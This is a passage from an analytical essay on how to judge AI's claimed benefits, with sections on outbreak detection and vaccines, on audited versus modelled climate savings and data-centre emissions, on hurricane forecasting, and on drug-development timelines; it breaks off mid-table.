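Thirty years without a pandemic would be weak evidence that the rate of pandemics had halved. Someone who initially thought the old rate and half that rate equally likely should end up only 62% confident that it had. A pandemic wouldn't prove failure, because the chance of at least one in a decade is 28% at the old rate and still 15% at half that rate. A pandemic in the 2030s should therefore lower the same person's confidence only from 50% to about 35%.

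The past rate of pandemics may not be a reliable baseline. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) warns that major health emergencies are coming closer together. If the underlying rate doubled and AI prevented half of all pandemics, the number of pandemics would stay the same and AI would appear to have done nothing.

### Catching outbreaks within days

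Small outbreaks happen often enough to provide much better statistics. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which says that health systems should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete the first response measures within 7 days after that. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) has since adopted the target.

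The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) analysed 148 outbreaks. Countries detected 62% of them on time, reported 75% on time and responded to 47% on time. They met all three deadlines in about 28% of the outbreaks.

If AI raised that 28% to 40%, evaluators would need about 240 outbreaks before the change and 240 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is feasible, since researchers assessed 1,415 outbreaks over 18 months in Thailand alone, according to 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

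AI helps most with the first step. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), WHO Africa's Etien Luc Koua says "epidemic intelligence" has cut detection time from 7 days to 2. One of the main tools scans news and social media for unusual illness, and 44 of the 47 countries in the region use it. But Koua's figure covers the whole system, including human analysts and routine reporting, so AI's share is unknown. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that AI also lets staff fighting Ebola produce a situation report in an hour instead of a day.

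Software can't easily fix many of the delays. In the 148 outbreaks, the most common problem was a lack of resources for the early response, followed by health workers not suspecting the disease and slow laboratory confirmation. In the newer five-country studies, the most widespread problem was patients seeking care late. Even if AI made every detection and notification happen on time, countries would meet the full target in at most 47% of outbreaks unless they also responded faster.

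### Does speed predict fewer deaths?

In theory, speed should save many lives, because outbreaks can grow exponentially. The Week's *Can AI-designed universal coronavirus vaccine pave the way for an Ebola shot?* (2026) reported 452 confirmed cases in the DRC in early June 2026, and ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reported 5,514 by 22 August. Confirmed cases therefore doubled about every three weeks, though better testing probably explains some of the increase.

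At that pace, detecting an outbreak *d* days earlier divides the number of cases at detection by 2^(*d*/21). Five days, the improvement Koua describes, would mean 15% fewer cases, and twelve weeks would mean one-sixteenth as many.

Countries met the full target most often for viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, doing so in 42% of those outbreaks. But the share of outbreaks that meet the target is a poor guide to total deaths because it counts every outbreak equally. A country could meet the target in 99 outbreaks and miss it in the one that kills thousands. Comparing fast responses with slow ones can also mislead. Doctors notice a disease sooner when it kills people quickly, so the outbreaks they detect first may be the deadliest.

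The result also depends on which date counts as the start of the outbreak. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* explains that, for a disease that doesn't normally circulate in an area, this is the date when the first known or linked patient develops symptoms. CEPI (2026), a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, puts the delay between the first case of the 2026 Ebola outbreak and the report to WHO at less than two weeks. But Omnicuris (2026), a medical education company, reports that genetic sequencing traced transmission back to February, about three months before the laboratory confirmation on 15 May. The country may have come close to the target on CEPI's dates, but it missed by months if transmission began in February.

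The judges of any milestone should therefore revise the start date when new evidence appears. They also need complete data, but the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* relies on countries to volunteer their results, and no database can include outbreaks that nobody noticed.

### Signals that nobody could confirm

Surveillance picked up possible warnings before the 2026 outbreak became known. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional Signals Preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak*, describe four clusters of haemorrhagic illness that their open-access monitoring programme flagged in the region in March and April. The cause of these clusters is still unresolved, so they may have been unrelated to the outbreak.

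Better scanning alone would not have settled this. Omnicuris reports that health workers mistook early Ebola cases for malaria and typhoid. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) also describes a critical gap in detection with GeneXpert, a widely used testing system. WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* promotes a tool that looks for risk factors such as deforestation and the bushmeat trade, but says the tool "cannot diagnose an outbreak". In October, WHO (2026) set a goal for every country to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030. Meeting it will require both software that finds rumours of rare viruses and laboratories that can test for them.

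*How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, June 2026) argued that AI was already showing its potential value. Thousands of people have died since then, but the argument could still be right, because the outbreak might have been even worse without AI. The deaths show, however, that a country can use modern surveillance tools every day and still fail to contain an epidemic.

### Vaccines in 100 days

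The 100 Days Mission is a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. IPPS, which monitors its progress, wrote in January 2026 that this was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on the priority diseases other than COVID had fallen by 29% in a year, and only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later phase of trials.

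The Ebola outbreak then tested the mission. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, so Day 100 fell on 25 August. The table compares the mission's aims with the situation that day, as described in IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) and Cullinan's *Ebola at 100 Days* (2026).

| | Aim | Position on Day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Accurate rapid tests approved for use beside the patient | WHO had listed three tests for emergency use, but six tests for use near patients were still awaiting evaluation |
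| Treatments | A first treatment with emergency authorisation | Two drugs were in a randomised trial |
| Vaccines | Emergency authorisation and readiness for mass production | Three trials had started, but no vaccine was authorised for this virus |

The response missed the mission's aims for treatments and vaccines, but researchers moved quickly. The treatment trial enrolled 200 people within 14 weeks, the fastest pace ever for a randomised trial of Ebola treatments. The first volunteers received Moderna's vaccine on Day 79. The DRC also received doses of Ervebo, a vaccine against a different Ebola virus, although nobody knew whether it would work against this one.

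AI could shorten this process by moving work to the years between outbreaks. IPPS hopes that researchers will use AI to build libraries of vaccine candidates for whole families of viruses. The Week reports on an early example, a coronavirus vaccine. To develop it, researchers at the University of Cambridge and the company DIOSynVax used AI to find features that many coronaviruses share. A Phase I trial with 39 adults found no serious adverse reactions but was too small to show whether the vaccine prevents disease.

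AI may also improve existing vaccines. IPPS cites VaxSeer, a system from MIT whose choices of flu strains outperformed WHO's in 9 of 10 seasons. Such a comparison can show that the chosen strains better matched the viruses that circulated, but not how many people would have avoided hospital.

Drug Target Review reports that the Southwest Research Institute in Texas used AI to look for antiviral drugs during the outbreak, and that a partner laboratory tests the candidates against live virus. None of this had produced an authorised vaccine or treatment by Day 100.

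CEPI's *100 Days Mission* estimates that a vaccine within 100 days could have prevented nearly 800 million COVID infections and over 15 million hospitalisations in lower-middle-income countries by the end of 2021. These counterfactual figures depend on assumptions about how quickly countries would have produced and distributed the doses.

The Ebola outbreak suggests a limit on the benefit of having a vaccine by Day 100. The DRC had recorded 2,642 deaths by then and more than 6,000 by the end of November, so even a perfect vaccine that reached everyone at risk on Day 100 could have prevented at most about 56% of the deaths. If transmission began in February, the virus had been spreading for about three months before the 100 days started. A milestone for AI should therefore measure the time from the first infection to the protection of most people at risk, with the date of authorisation as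 an intermediate step.

### Outbreak sizes and rehearsals

The final size of an outbreak is much closer to the outcome people care about. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases in the DRC by 17 November, 48.9% of them fatal. At that rate, preventing 1,000 cases would prevent roughly 490 deaths. The count passed 12,000 nine days later, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak in Congo reaches 12,000 cases* (2026).

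Average outbreak size is of little use here because one huge outbreak dominates it. The 2012 outbreak had 59 cases, Uganda's part of the 2026 outbreak had 20, and the DRC's part has had about 12,000. The average is about 4,000, which is far from all three. The share of outbreaks that exceed a fixed size, such as 100 cases, would be a more stable measure.

Although an outbreak's size is a good guide to deaths, it doesn't reliably show what AI contributed. Uganda ended its outbreak in August, while WHO calls insecurity the greatest obstacle in the DRC. Cullinan reports attacks on treatment centres and low public trust. Over three weeks in October and November, 452 of the DRC's 720 Ebola deaths occurred outside treatment centres. If the fighting stopped, outbreaks might become much smaller even if AI did not improve.

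Simulation exercises avoid some of these problems. Officials rehearse their response to a fictional outbreak, as more than 15 countries did in WHO's Exercise Polaris in April 2025. Organisers could randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, give them all the same scenario, and measure how long each team takes to identify the threat and how many simulated people die. This would isolate AI's effect on decisions better than a real outbreak could.

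However, good performance in an exercise is weak evidence that fewer people would die in a real outbreak. The organisers decide which difficulties to include, and simulated patients can't distrust a clinic or hide from contact tracers. Most exercises also aim to find weaknesses, not to produce comparable scores. Unannounced drills in working clinics would be more convincing, since they would also test whether anyone acts on a warning.

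### AI's record so far

Early attempts to use AI against epidemics went badly. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from people's searches. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about twice the CDC's figure. David Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that some search terms had matched past flu data only by chance or because they were also common in winter. Google's changes to its search engine also altered what people typed.

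During COVID, researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. By early 2021, Laure Wynants and colleagues had reviewed 232 of them and found only two promising enough for further testing. Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers on models that analyzed chest scans and judged none of the models ready for clinical use. Some developers had used children's scans as examples of people without COVID, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

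Newer forecasting systems have done much better. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write forecasting programs, test them and improve the best ones. The system forecast flu, COVID and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common cause of lung infection, live during the American winter of 2025–26. Its combined forecasts consistently matched or beat those the CDC assembles from human teams' models.

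The CDC's combined flu forecast is a demanding comparison. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that it was among the best every year, while machine-learning models generally did worse than statistical ones in the earlier seasons. A live test is much stronger evidence than a test on old data. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), AI-written COVID forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's combined forecast, but the outcomes were already known at the time of the test.

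*EpiGuard* (2026) comes closer to outbreak detection. Its AI agent used 12 weeks of case counts to predict the next four, and picked up a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official notice. This was a single case study using past data, so it can't show how often the system would raise false alarms. The CDC's forecasters know which diseases to watch each winter, but preventing a pandemic may depend on recognising a new virus, which would have no 12-week record to predict from.

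### A criterion that could work

The most useful test would be whether outbreaks stay smaller where people use AI. As with medical tools, governments could introduce the AI tool to different areas in random order and record how many outbreaks exceed 100 cases. If 20% do so without the tool and 15% with it, evaluators would need about 900 outbreaks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if outbreaks in the same region tend to be similar in size. They should also count false alarms, because each one takes investigators away from other work.

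Such a trial could show that AI made large outbreaks less common. To estimate how much AI had lowered the risk of a pandemic, researchers would also have to model how often a large outbreak becomes a global one. Even then, they could never identify a particular pandemic that AI had prevented. The estimate must also account for any risk that AI adds, because IPPS warns that AI could create new biological risks. Halving the share of outbreaks that become pandemics would not reduce the number of pandemics if the number of outbreaks doubled.

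## How would AI's effect on climate change be measured?

Google leaders Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026) write in *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* that if people develop AI responsibly, its environmental benefits will "vastly outweigh its costs", though they add that success is not guaranteed. The costs are fairly easy to estimate from electricity use. The benefits are much harder to estimate, even though governments already count greenhouse gas emissions, because they depend on what would have happened without AI.

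### Why global temperature is a poor criterion

Global temperature is close to what people care about, but it responds too slowly to be a useful measure. Much of the carbon dioxide (CO₂) that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total emitted over many decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂.

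Suppose AI cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year for ten years, which is about as much as the International Energy Agency thinks existing applications could do. The effect on temperature would be

(14 ÷ 1,000) × 0.45°C ≈ 0.006°C.

Natural causes such as El Niño often change the global average temperature by 0.1°C or more from one year to the next, so nobody could detect AI's contribution.

Temperature also depends heavily on policy. Warming would slow if governments closed their coal plants, even if AI had done nothing, and it could continue despite large emissions cuts from AI if they built more. Emissions respond faster than temperature, but a country's total has just as many causes, so an evaluator has to estimate AI's part separately.

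### Avoided emissions and the choice of baseline

The usual measure of that part is avoided emissions:

avoided emissions = emissions in an assumed world without AI − actual emissions.

AI's effect on emissions would be measured as the difference between actual emissions and an estimate of what they would have been without AI. Researchers can check actual emissions against fuel and electricity records, but they have to use a model to estimate emissions without AI. They can change the result a lot by changing their assumptions about what the world would have been like without AI.

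Google's Solar API uses aerial images to estimate how much sunlight a roof gets. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report that campaign groups commissioned, examined Google's claim that the tool would help its partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes through solar installations in 2024. According to the footnotes, that figure covers all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels the tool assisted. This assumes that none of those roofs would have had panels without the tool, but many of the owners would presumably have bought them anyway, after an installer measured the roof in person. If the tool was responsible for 5% of the installations, the reduction attributable to it would be 300,000 tonnes.

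Fuel-efficient routing in Google Maps has a more sensible baseline. Google estimates the fuel saved by predicting how much drivers would otherwise have used and subtracting the total used on the efficient routes they chose. This still credits the software with savings from drivers who already knew the efficient route and would have taken it anyway.

In Brandt (2026), *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's sustainability chief gives two easily confused totals for emissions avoided in 2025. Google says nine of its products, including Maps, the Solar API and Nest thermostats, helped other people cut emissions by 41 million tonnes, about three times Google's own emissions. It also says it avoided 58 million tonnes in its own operations and supply chain by using efficient hardware and software and buying clean energy.

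The 58 million tonnes are savings compared with a hypothetical Google that built the same data centres but took none of these measures. If Google built twice as many data centres and bought twice as much clean power, this figure would double, and Google's actual emissions might double too. A large figure for avoided emissions can therefore partly reflect fast growth. In 2025 Google's electricity demand grew by 37%. Emissions from its operations fell by 2%, but those from its supply chain rose by 25%.

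Outside checking is limited too. The auditor's letter to Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, covers a schedule of selected figures and expresses "no conclusion" on the rest of the environmental report. Readers should check that a figure is on that schedule before treating it as audited.

### Where "5 to 10 percent" came from

The best-known estimate of AI's potential is that it could cut global emissions by 5–10%. It comes from *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. The whole derivation is one sentence, which takes the 5–10% reduction from BCG's "experience with clients" and applies it to all of the world's roughly 53 billion tonnes of emissions, giving a cut of 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes.

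The article describes two clients, and neither reached a 5% cut in emissions. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. Degot and colleagues explain that the company was already fairly efficient and calculate that the industry as a whole could do better. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1–1.5%. A cut of 1–3% in all global emissions would be 0.5 to 1.6 billion tonnes, but even that estimate would be generous, since a method for tuning steelworks can't do much about emissions from cattle or deforestation.

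*Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher et al., 2023), a joint report by BCG and Google, gives BCG's figure as a 5–10% cut in emissions that AI could help achieve by 2030. It cites the earlier BCG article as a study, but the original sentence in that article gives no date. The joint report also counts "advanced analytics" as AI, so some ordinary statistics would qualify.

Google announced the result in *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023) and attributed it to "our new report". Joshi, who traced the figure back to the client anecdote, found Google still using it in a policy paper for the European Union in April 2025. The figure may turn out to be roughly right by luck, but it is evidence only of BCG's optimism about its own services.

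### Two more serious estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a much more careful analysis in its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The IEA's *AI and climate change* explains that the agency estimated how much existing AI applications would reduce emissions in 2035 if they were widely used. For instance, better routes and driving can make vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of the energy they use. Together, such applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, which is around 5% of energy-related emissions according to the report, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate leaves out any breakthroughs AI might make, such as a better battery.

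The IEA acknowledges that this is only potential. It says there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect might be marginal even in 2035. A year later, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the agency still found adoption in the energy industry slow and fragmented, with companies short of digital skills and usable data.

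Joshi found some weak references in the IEA's report. The reference for a claim that AI can avoid up to half of wasted building materials leads to the website of a company that sells construction estimates, and the one for a claim about fuel savings on cruise ships leads to a site with no named authors. Joshi looked at the written claims and not at the IEA's modelling, so the weak references don't show that the figure of 1.4 billion tonnes is wrong.

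In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger figure, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors. They criticise the 5–10% figure because its method is undisclosed and it comes from companies that sell AI.

The researchers assume that a new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They rate how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon technology is on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green, and convert the ratings into a position on the curve. Then they judge how AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. For electricity and cars, they add an estimate of how much more efficiently AI would let people use the equipment.

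| Sector | What AI is supposed to do | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Raise the output of solar and wind plants, relative to their capacity, by up to 20% | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as animal products | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | Encourage vehicle sharing, improve batteries and place chargers better | 0.5–0.6 |

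Nearly all of the difference between 3.2 and 5.4 billion comes from food. In the high estimate, AI makes alternative proteins match the price of every kind of meat and dairy product, and they take 27–50% of the market instead of 8–14%. Whether people would give up that much meat depends on taste, culture and farm policy as well as on AI.

The electricity figure relies on an upper limit, "up to 20%". If AI raised output by 5%, the saving would be 0.45 billion tonnes instead of 1.8 billion, assuming it scales in proportion. The baseline also assumes that governments keep the climate pledges they have announced. The underlying data are not public, so outsiders can't easily test any of this, and part of Stern and colleagues' criticism of BCG also applies to their own work.

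| Estimate | Method | Saving per year | Potential or achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Experience with clients, scaled up to the world | 2.6–5.3 billion tonnes | Potential |
| IEA | Wide use of existing applications | 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 | Potential |
| Stern and colleagues | Faster adoption and better use of low-carbon technology in three sectors | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes by 2035 | Potential |
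| Google | Nine products, each against a modelled baseline | 41 million tonnes in 2025 | Presented as achieved, but not measured against controls |

The only figure for savings that have supposedly happened covers one company, Google, and is about a thirtieth of the savings the IEA estimates are possible. The worldwide total must be higher, but nobody has measured it.

Joshi surveyed 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in eight prominent sources and found that 26% cited published academic work and 36% cited nothing. Some of the cited papers report measured reductions, so it is fair to conclude that AI saves some emissions, but nobody knows how much.

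### AI's own emissions

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, and demand had grown by 17% that year, as the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three quarters of the increase. AI's part of the growth is therefore

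¾ × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 386 terawatt-hours a year.

One terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour causes 0.4 tonnes of CO₂, a common round number, the extra electricity would cause

386 million × 0.4 ≈ 155 million tonnes a year.

The IEA's figures allow a better estimate than 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its April 2025 report put data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes. The 17% growth implies that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which gives 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the agency's newer projection. If emissions rise by that much while electricity use slightly more than doubles, the average must fall to about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour. AI's extra electricity would then cause around 140 million tonnes of emissions a year in 2030.

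Before this growth, AI was already emitting an estimated 33 to 80 million tonnes in 2025, according to the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, whom Joshi cites. Adding the growth to that gives very roughly 170 to 220 million tonnes in 2030, or about 0.5–0.6% of the 35 billion tonnes the world now emits by burning fuel. That is a small share of the world's emissions, though large for one industry. The total excludes emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

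An average emissions rate can also misstate the emissions from new demand. Joshi describes companies building gas plants beside data centres and utilities keeping old coal plants open to supply them. A coal plant emits around 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so if coal supplied all of AI's extra electricity, the estimate would rise from 140 million tonnes to about 350 million. New wind and solar farms built for data centres would lower the estimate, provided nobody would have built them otherwise.

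The IEA expects its 1.4 billion tonnes of potential savings by 2035 to be four times data centres' emissions in its main scenario and three times in its high-growth one. A quarter to a third of those savings would therefore offset the emissions of all data centres, including those unrelated to AI. IEA staff conclude in RiEnergia that the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate change and the hope that it will solve the problem both appear overstated, which seems right given the available numbers.

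### Which AI gets the credit?

Comparing AI's total savings with its total emissions obscures the fact that they come largely from different kinds of AI. The AI that forecasts wind or spots roofs is mostly small and specialised, whereas chatbots and image generators use most of the electricity. Joshi quotes the computer scientist David Rolnick, a founder of the field's main research network: "We can have the former without the latter." Joshi also cites scenarios for 2030 from the energy company Schneider Electric, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as older kinds of AI.

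If that is right, the savings from wind forecasts don't justify the data-centre boom, because the forecasts would exist without it. Joshi classes 150 of the 154 claims as "traditional" AI. That count is less decisive than it looks, because he includes narrow-purpose generative models in that group and counts claims instead of tonnes of emissions. His sources also date from 2025 or earlier. General-purpose models may now be helping engineers design better batteries, but that would need evidence.

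### Rebound effects and fossil fuels

When a tool makes something cheaper or easier, people tend to do more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10%, and people respond by driving 5% further. Fuel use becomes 0.90 × 1.05 = 94.5% of what it was, so nearly half of the expected saving is lost. If people drove more than about 11% further, emissions would rise.

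The IEA gives self-driving cars that draw passengers away from public transport as an example of a rebound effect. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi service, is one of the nine products counted in Google's figure of 41 million tonnes. A ride in an electric taxi saves emissions if the passenger would otherwise have driven a petrol car, but adds emissions if they would have taken the train or stayed at home. Google acknowledges in its *2023 Environmental Report* that reductions in one area can lead to increases in another and that these effects are difficult to control for. Stern and colleagues leave out all rebound effects. They expect some to be favourable, such as energy savings that free up power for capturing carbon.

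They also leave out AI's effect on high-emission industries, although oil and gas companies use AI to find deposits and extract more from them. Machine learning helped BCG's oil and gas client, for example, prevent breakdowns and lower its emissions by 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes a year. Burning a barrel of oil releases around 0.43 tonnes of CO₂, so if fewer breakdowns let the company sell even 13,000 more barrels a year, about 35 a day, burning them would cancel the whole reduction. Some of those barrels would replace oil from other producers, so the net increase in emissions would be smaller, but an account that counts only the company's own emissions would miss it.

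### Criteria that can be audited

A better criterion would start with energy meter readings and compare places that use AI with similar places that don't. This is easier for energy than for most of medicine, because companies already record their energy use and can often switch the AI software off for comparison.

| Setting | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Metered energy over a full year | Similar buildings that a lottery assigns to get the software a year later |
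| Cement and steel plants | Fuel and electricity, per tonne of product and in total | The same plant, with AI control on in some weeks and off in others, in random order |
| Power grids | Fuel burnt, and wind and solar power wasted | Regions that receive the AI system later, in random order |
| Road transport | Total fuel use, including any extra trips | Cities or delivery fleets that receive the routing tool later |

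A trial needs more sites to detect a smaller saving. Suppose the yearly change in energy use varies between similar buildings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A trial would then need about 35 buildings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving, and almost 900 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 2% saving. The IEA expects a better fuel mix to improve the efficiency of cement production by a little more than 2%. Few cement plants are willing to join a trial, so switching the software on and off within one plant is the better design.

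Auditors should choose sites at random from a full list of installations, since companies would otherwise offer their best ones. They should measure total energy use as well as energy per unit of output, because efficiency gains can lead companies to produce more, and only the total will show whether this has offset the savings. They should deduct the emissions caused by running the AI from any reduction they find. For oil and gas companies, they should also count the emissions from the fuel sold.

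A success criterion for 2035 could then have two levels. AI would pass if its audited savings, scaled up from the random sample, exceeded the emissions of the data centres and chips it uses. It would be a major success if the savings also reached 700 million tonnes a year, half the potential savings estimated by the IEA. This criterion would not count discoveries, because trials in buildings and factories would not measure their effect. If AI helped find a cheaper solar cell, for example, an evaluator would have to estimate how much sooner the cell arrived because of AI.

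### Hurricanes

An emissions target would also leave out the ways AI helps people live with a changing climate, since these don't lower emissions. Hurricane forecasting is probably the best example so far. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that, up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. An extra day of warning can be enough to evacuate a hospital or move a town's residents inland.

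Meteorologists can run older models on the same storm as an AI model and compare each forecast with the storm's actual path, so AI's contribution to forecast accuracy is much better established than its contribution to cutting emissions. Its effect on deaths is harder to measure because few hurricanes hit any one coast in a given year, one bad storm can account for most of a decade's deaths, and a forecast helps only people who hear the warning and have somewhere to go.

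Flood forecasts have the same limitation. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says its flood information covers more than two billion people in around 150 countries, but that figure counts everyone living where a forecast exists. A milestone for adaptation should instead measure how many people received a warning in time to act, and whether fewer of them died than in comparable floods without warnings.

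## How long should one wait before a missing benefit counts against AI?

Meteorologists can check a hurricane forecast within days, so they soon learned how good the AI models were. Testing a drug takes years, so the lack of an AI-discovered cure in 2026 could mean that AI can't find cures, or only that nobody has finished testing its candidates. A fair waiting period should allow for unavoidable delays, but it must have a limit.

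### The case for patience

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 with the example of electricity. The light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920, about forty years after the first power stations, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper.

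Factory buildings were one reason the gains from electric power came late. History News Network explains that a single steam engine drove all the machines through belts, so owners built multistory factories around it. Replacing that engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

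Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turn this into a general model. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends money on training people and redesigning work. Those costs appear in the statistics, but the resulting improvements to the firm mostly don't, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the improvements raise output, and because they were never counted as investment, measured productivity growth is too high. The error first dips and then rises, like a J. After correcting for it, they estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. They found that AI's contribution to the error was still small but growing.

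The J-curve combines a real delay with a measurement error, and only the delay applies to health. National accounts can miss the value of a reorganised hospital, but if fewer patients die, death records will show it. Hospitals may well need years to reorganise around AI, but that delay can't explain why a benefit that has already reached patients would be missing from the figures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out their four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. Each step depends on the one before, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades.

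On that view, nobody should expect much lower death rates by 2036. But Amodei told investors that cancer would be a relic in less than a decade. If that prediction fails, he can't defend it by citing the slower timetable of people who never believed his.

### Where the comparison may fail

AI could spread much faster than electricity because it runs on computers and networks that people already have. It might also help with the reorganising, which electric motors could not do. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what is left for them if machines take over mental work too. If AI can both read a hospital's scans and redesign its procedures, forty years is far too long to wait.

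Results could also take longer to assess in medicine than in manufacturing. A factory owner could measure the output of a new layout within weeks, while a doctor may have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer has returned.

Electricity is also a selective example. Economists study it because it succeeded, and the supporters of many failed inventions could have asked for the same patience. Its history shows that success can follow a long delay, but a delay isn't evidence that success is coming. It's also unclear when AI's forty years began. They end in 2052 if counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

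### How soon could a cure arrive?

Drug development gives a firmer estimate of the waiting time. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts median clinical development for innovative drugs at 8.3 years. For a drug that entered trials at the start of 2026,

2026 + 8.3 ≈ 2034,

even if AI had discovered it in an afternoon. The same sum, run backwards, gives the latest date at which a cure could enter trials and still meet a promised deadline.

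| Promise | Usual pace (8.3 years) | Trials a fifth faster (6.6 years) | One-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, taken as the end of 2035 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 | End of 2034 |
| Amodei, November 2036 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 | November 2035 |

Before human trials, researchers must also find the drug and test it in the laboratory and in animals. At Novartis, the Swiss drug company, early discovery takes four years on average, and AI can save up to two years. A project that began in December 2026 and took two years to reach human trials would therefore finish in early 2037, a few months after Amodei's deadline. At the 10.5-year average that LEAP's pessimists used, a drug would have had to enter trials by May 2026 to meet the deadline.

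Half of successful drugs take less than the median time, so a few cures by 2036 are quite possible. Making four major groups of diseases rare by then would be harder, because the treatments would have to enter trials within about two years, nearly all succeed, and reach most patients almost at once. Amodei's timetable therefore depends on much faster trials. The lower end of the range in his 2024 essay, five years from the arrival of powerful AI, is shorter than the median time for clinical development alone.

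### What zero approvals in 2026 should change

By late 2023 AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials, according to OpenAI, which also reports that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I are eventually approved. At that rate about six of the 75 will succeed. Most of them had been in trials for only three to six years by the end of 2026, so suppose 5% of the eventual approvals should have come by then. The expected number is

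75 × 7.9% × 5% ≈ 0.3,

and the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−0.3), or about 74%. If AI had doubled the success rate, that chance would still be 55%.

The table extends the calculation, assuming that 40% of the eventual approvals should come by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2032. These shares are guesses, but any reasonable shares would give the same pattern.

| No approvals by the end of | Chance if AI-discovered drugs succeed at the usual rate | Chance if they succeed twice as often |
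|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 74% | 55% |
| 2029 | 9% | 1% |
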